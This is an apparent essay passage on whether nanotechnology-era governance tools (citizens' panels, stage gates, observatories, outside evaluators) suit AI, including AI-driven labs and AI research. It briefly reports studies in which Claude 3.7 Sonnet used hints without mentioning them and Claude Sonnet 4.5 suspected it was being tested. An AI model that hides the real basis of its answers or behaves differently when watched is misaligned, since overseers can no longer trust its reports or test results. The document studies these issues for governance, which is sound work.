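A STIR conversation needs a researcher who is making a decision, but in Ginkgo's laboratory there was nobody to ask about any individual recipe among the 36,000. Logs can partly substitute for the conversation because they can record every choice and result. They work well for Bayesian software, whose choices an inspector can recalculate, but are less reliable as a record of a language model's reasons. When Anthropic researchers put hints into test questions in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often used a hint to reach its answer but mentioned it in only about a quarter of those cases.

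People still decide what the loop is for. In OpenAI's project they chose to minimise the cost of a gram of protein, a goal that gave GPT-5 no reason to economise on the 580 plastic plates. Before the first round, a visiting social scientist could have asked the team what else they wanted to limit. One such conversation could have changed thousands of experiments, whereas a conversation in a STIR laboratory usually affected one. The visitor would need to arrive earlier than in STIR and talk to the people who write the goals and the lists of permitted ingredients. None of the three public programmes requires such a visit or anything similar.

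A stage gate like the one for SPICE needs a pause in the work, and self-driving laboratories often have natural ones. Somebody had to load the ingredients at Ginkgo anyway, so a reviewer could have looked over each of the six batches without much delay. The reviewer could not have read 6,000 recipes but could have noticed a new ingredient or a sudden change of direction. The operators of a fully automated laboratory that runs continuously would have to program such pauses.

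Research inside an AI company has fewer natural stopping points, and a waiting period would create one. But the SPICE panel also had criteria to apply, and it advised a funder that could refuse to go ahead. Anthropic's 14-day wait ends on schedule, and the commitment does not make the next step depend on what anyone has found. The proposed law would come closer to a real gate, since an agency could lengthen the wait. Its tests would still be about safety and security, with no equivalent of the SPICE criteria on possible uses, purpose and public opinion.

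Review before release is the most familiar substitute for a gate, and it works reasonably well for a research paper or a model that customers will use. It comes too late for AI that speeds up AI research, because a company can use a new model in its own laboratories for months before any customer sees it. Amodei's proposal to require risk assessments before internal use addresses this problem, but Anthropic's pause on general releases doesn't because it allows internal research to continue.

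The European expert group's societal observatory would have had to watch research as it happened, which now requires data that companies hold. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are the closest equivalent so far. METR saw far more than an academic could have, and its findings embarrassed the company a little, so the access was real. But the observatory was also meant to support public debate, and the public did not see most of METR's evidence. METR acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report. A subpoena would not depend on the company's goodwill, and members of Congress could read the sensitive parts in private.

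Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators continuously, and Amodei says that a White House accord on superintelligence has encouraged similar steps across the industry. These evaluators examine whether safety practices work. Nobody has asked them to study how the research affects society, which was the observatory's other task. Companies that run self-driving laboratories do not appear to face comparable outside scrutiny.

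Nothing has replaced the citizens' panel. Logs and evaluators can show what a laboratory is doing and whether it is safe, but not whether people want the results, which is what a panel considers. A panel would not need access to company secrets or a pause in the work. The Energy Department listed its 26 challenges before most of the research began, and a few dozen citizens could have spent a month on that list, as the panellists of 2008 did on human enhancement.

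## How far nanotechnology resembles AI as a thing to govern

Using citizens' panels or stage gates borrowed from nanotechnology to govern AI makes sense only if the two technologies are alike in the ways those tools depend on. The best-known comparison presents nanotechnology as an example for AI to follow, but it credits the field with more success than the record supports.

### Nanotechnology as a good example

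Andrew Maynard, by then a professor at Arizona State University, and his colleague Sean Dudley compared the governance of the two fields in a 2023 commentary for *Nature Nanotechnology*, which they summarised in The Conversation. People in nanotechnology feared a repeat of the backlash against genetic modification, so early on they consulted campaigners, companies and scholars, including many who knew little about the science. Maynard and Dudley say that this led to partnerships, shared standards and the OECD's safety work, and helped the field to thrive. They thought AI was going the opposite way, because the White House was giving priority to the heads of AI companies and Senate hearings favoured technical experts.

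They argue that people who do not know how a technology works can often understand what it would mean for them. The 2008 citizens' forum supports this, since its panellists had no training in nanotechnology but asked for better regulators and fair access.

The history is less convincing. Many people took part in discussions of nanotechnology, but few changed a decision. Maynard and Dudley count the 2003 Act and the Arizona centre among the field's successes, but the Act gave outsiders no power over research, and no decision-maker appears to have used the forum's advice. Maynard himself complained in 2008 about slow progress on safety policy.

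AI companies have also been less closed than the commentary suggested. In October 2023 Anthropic published an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. The company later added a principle on disability rights from that exercise to the rules for training its Claude 3 models. This is a small result, and the company was free to ignore the other principles, but the 2008 forum had no such effect on any product.

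Maynard has since argued that policymakers mean something different by "responsible AI" than scholars mean by responsible innovation, according to ASU News' *Professor argues for risk-innovation framework in responsible AI advancement* (2024). Responsible AI usually concerns how a system behaves, for example whether it discriminates, while responsible innovation also concerns whether anybody should build it.

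### Old remedies with known weaknesses

Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, in *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, read 49 AI policy documents that governments, international bodies, consultancies and campaign groups published between 2016 and 2018. Many blamed a few large companies for neglecting public needs and recommended public engagement as a remedy. They gave little attention to problems familiar to anyone who has run such exercises: the exercises are expensive, participants may not agree, and well-organised interests can take them over. Industry dominated the European Commission's 52-member expert group on AI, and Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, called the process "ethics washing".

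*Good governance as a response to discontents?* (Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues, 2021), a companion article on the same documents, found that they warned that regulation could stifle innovation and that AI was too uncertain or too hard to define to be regulated, but rarely raised these doubts about codes of ethics. The 2008 nanotechnology code shows that they should have, since scientists could not agree on what its principle of accountability meant. The article also noted that AI ethics borrows heavily from medical ethics, which assumes that the research is worth doing and focuses on protecting patients.

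Their own remedies have a similar weakness. They recommend that AI policy learn from responsible innovation, and mention only briefly that each suggestion has limitations. By the time they wrote, most of the EU's research programme had applied responsible innovation superficially or not at all. The complaint about codes is also weaker in Europe now that it has a binding AI law.

It still applies to much international policy. In *Governance fix?*, Ulnicane (2025) extends the analysis to the first international initiatives on generative AI, including the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. More than 100 civil society organisations and individuals signed an open letter complaining that the summit shut out the people AI would affect most.

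### The missing outcry

Nanotechnology has a good reputation partly because it never provoked a public backlash. Brigitte Nerlich, a scholar of language and science, wrote in *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies* (Making Science Public, 2018) that the expected outcry never came "despite of (or because of)" all the public engagement. The physicist Richard Jones, who took part in several British engagement exercises, looked back on the same two decades in *Between promise, fear and disillusion* (Soft Machines) and described a growing disillusion with technological progress as economic growth slowed.

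There was some protest against nanotechnology, but nothing on the scale of the GM dispute. In August 2011 a parcel bomb injured two professors at a Mexican university, and the group responsible said it opposed nanotechnology. France held a national debate in 2009 and 2010, with events planned in 17 cities. Protesters who thought the government had already made up its mind disrupted so many meetings that the organisers cancelled several.

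The lack of protest over nanotechnology could mean that public engagement worked or that there was little to protest about. The small number of people involved points to the second explanation. *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*, published by Soft Machines, describes the best-known British exercises, which included a citizens' jury in Halifax in 2005. Physics World reported that less than 30 per cent of the population had heard of nanotechnology when a British working group studied the subject. A few dozen participants cannot have calmed a country of 60 million people, most of whom had no opinion to change.

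Engagement could still have worked indirectly, by changing what funders and companies did. In 2008, for example, a public consultation helped EPSRC decide what to support in nanotechnology for healthcare. To show that engagement prevented a backlash in this way, historians would need to find products that would have angered people if companies hadn't dropped or redesigned them in response to it. Nobody seems to have compiled a list of such products.

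Comparing technologies is more useful than comparing countries for judging how public engagement affects protest. France held a large debate and had more protest than most countries, but a government may hold a debate because it expects trouble. Nerlich points out that synthetic biology also drew little public attention, but it had plenty of engagement too, so it cannot settle the question. Quantum computing is a better test because governments have spent billions on it with much less public engagement, and it has hardly provoked any protest either.

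Greenpeace seems to have moved on from nanotechnology because it found the category too broad to campaign against, rather than because consultation won it over. The World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017) quotes a Greenpeace campaigner who wished the organisation had worried less about "the 'ology'" and more about which things were really dangerous. "We probably lost ten years because of this," the campaigner said. Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, had argued that nanotechnology was more a social and political project than a new scientific field, which would explain why there was so little to oppose.

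The products also stopped being labelled as nanotechnology. A recent essay, *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, notes that shops sell televisions with quantum dots (tiny light-emitting crystals) without mentioning nanotechnology. Messenger RNA vaccines against Covid-19 depend on fatty nanoparticles to carry the RNA into cells. Those vaccines met fierce opposition, including rumours that they contained tiny robots, and there is no sign that two decades of engagement on nanotechnology helped.

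There was probably little about nanotechnology to protest. A government that wants the public to accept AI should therefore not expect consultation to achieve that, though it can still consult people to make better decisions. Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon (2014) called engagement "necessary but insufficient" in *Why should we promote public engagement with science?* and admitted that its advocates, themselves included, could be accused of promising too much.

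### Money and speed

*Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* puts the US government's total funding for its nanotechnology initiative since 2001 at a little over $45 billion. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 alone, much of it for AI. Private investors also moved into nanotechnology once it had products to sell, but private money now pays for nearly all of the most advanced AI.

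This weakens every mechanism that works through research grants, such as a reserved share for social research, a code written into grant contracts or a goal set before a call for proposals. A tax could apply the principle behind the reserved share, but only a legislature can impose one. A levy of 1 per cent on the four companies' spending in 2025 would have raised $4 billion, nearly twice the nanotechnology initiative's budget for 2024. Grant conditions still work for publicly funded research, which includes most university biology and the government programmes for automated science.

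Commercial pressure also makes voluntary openness hard to sustain. In *Three things that Synthetic Biology should learn from Nanotechnology* (Soft Machines), Jones doubted that transparency alone could last in an industry that had to earn large commercial returns. Evaluators who work inside an AI company at its invitation face the same problem.

AI also changes faster. Roco estimates that revenue from products that depended on nanotechnology grew by about 25 per cent a year between 2000 and 2020, doubling roughly every three years. In 2025 METR estimated that the length of the software tasks leading AI models could complete had been doubling about every seven months. The two rates are only loosely comparable, because one measures revenue and the other ability. Still, the OECD took 11 years to publish a guideline for the measurement on which the EU's definition of nanomaterials depends, and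 anything that doubles every seven months would double almost 19 times in that period.

Slow standards and reviews every three or four years therefore suit AI badly. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI policy, presents anticipatory governance as a response to this mismatch, which lawyers call the pacing problem. It uses a Delphi survey, in which participants answer questions over several rounds and can respond to one another's views. Such a survey is quicker than writing a standard, although a question about a particular model could be out of date by the last round. Questions about purpose stay relevant for longer, so a panel on AI in biology could still debate whether treating disease should come before enhancing healthy people, as the panellists of 2008 did.

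### Contact with the public

Few people ever knowingly used nanotechnology, whereas Ulnicane describes ChatGPT in *Governance fix for generative AI?* as a tool that everyone could play with. By October 2025, OpenAI counted 800 million weekly users. People who use a technology at work have reasons to object to it and sometimes the power to do so. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days. They won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI, which was more binding than anything a nanotechnology panel obtained.

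AI already has a public, with its own unions and campaigns, which weakens the lesson that governments have to create a public for a new technology by recruiting panellists and sending them briefings. But most people encounter AI only through chatbots. Protein design tools and self-driving laboratories are about as remote from daily life as carbon nanotubes were. For AI in biology and automated science, a recruited panel is still one of the few ways to find out what people think once they have learned something about the subject.

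### Harm and measurement

Most of the worry about nanomaterials came to be about exposure, such as breathing in fibres, where the risk rises with the dose. A factory that halves the dust in its air lowers the risk to every worker. But halving the number of people who use a dangerous biological tool hardly changes the risk of misuse if the one user who wants to cause an epidemic is still among them. Exposure limits and average results are therefore of little help against misuse. Checks at the point where someone has to obtain something physical, such as DNA, are more useful.

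AI can also cause harm that nobody intended, because an AI system can act. Software that directs a laboratory might try a reaction that no one thought to forbid. An AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested, which a nanotube does not. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it suspected it was being tested. A good result is then weaker evidence of what the model would do in ordinary use. The European chemicals rules are still a useful example, because their drafters worked out why the standard tests failed for particles and then changed the tests.

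The difference in measurement between nanotechnology and AI is smaller than it seems. A particle has a definite size and a model's ability is harder to measure, but regulators of nanomaterials also spent years without an agreed method of measurement.

Unlike size, an ability is much harder to rule out than to demonstrate, since a better prompt or an extra tool may bring it out after a model has been tested. Classifying an AI model once before sale, as is usual for a chemical, is therefore not enough. For both nanotechnology and AI, the test needs to be settled before a legal duty depends on it.

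### Other precedents

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) treat nanotechnology as a warning for AI. They point to a public quarrel between Eric Drexler, who had imagined molecular assemblers, and Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist. Smalley argued that an assembler's "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to work in such a small space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they moved. Stix and Maas think the quarrel reduced the field to a caricature and made it miss a chance to unite behind responsible development. They fear the same could happen in AI, where some people worry about present harms and others about much more powerful future systems.

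The timing counts against part of this argument. The exchange appeared in print on 1 December 2003, and President Bush signed the nanotechnology Act two days later, so the quarrel did not stop Congress from acting. The quarrel may have made later officials more willing to dismiss anything futuristic, including AI. The remedy Stix and Maas propose is sound in any case, because people can agree on a measure without agreeing on the reasons for it, as AI companies, DNA makers and biosecurity groups have done on synthesis screening.

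They prefer the precedent of recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules. The US government issued guidelines based on these rules in 1976. Asilomar is a good example of researchers acting before anyone was hurt. But the organisers left out biological weapons and most ethical questions, nearly all the participants were experts, and there was no large industry yet to object. An open letter in March 2023 asking AI laboratories to pause for six months gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but none of the leading laboratories paused.

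Nuclear technology is the most popular comparison for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use it. Many discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and most of those also stress the obstacles. Software is harder to inspect than uranium, companies lead the work, and no event has produced the kind of agreement about danger that followed Hiroshima. Advanced chips are physical and come from few suppliers, so governments could control them somewhat as they control nuclear material. But anyone who steals a trained model can copy it, which is impossible with uranium.

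Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even where it fails. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. Rules for AI that lock in one country's lead would probably be rejected for the same reason. For a government that wants to negotiate with China, this lesson is more useful than any in the nanotechnology record.

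The two traditions can also be combined. In *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, Verma and Williams (2025) call for anticipatory governance of AI in nuclear power, supported by a global observatory. They note that earlier attempts with self-driving cars and geoengineering produced one-off public engagement exercises rather than whole systems of governance. The Arizona centre came closer, but it was a research project with no governing role, so AI regulators have no working system to copy.

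In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) makes the most practical suggestion, which is to match the precedent to the kind of AI. Nuclear controls may suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can find. The light rules of the early internet may suit AI that poses little risk. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, Vermeer suggests genetic engineering as the precedent.

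Under this scheme, AI that speeds up AI research belongs with nuclear technology because it needs enormous amounts of computing power. Biological design tools belong with genetic engineering because a university laboratory can build one. Nanotechnology is not the closest match for controlling the danger in either case. But nuclear controls and the Asilomar rules barely addressed what the public wanted from the research, and the nanotechnology programmes left a much fuller record on that question.
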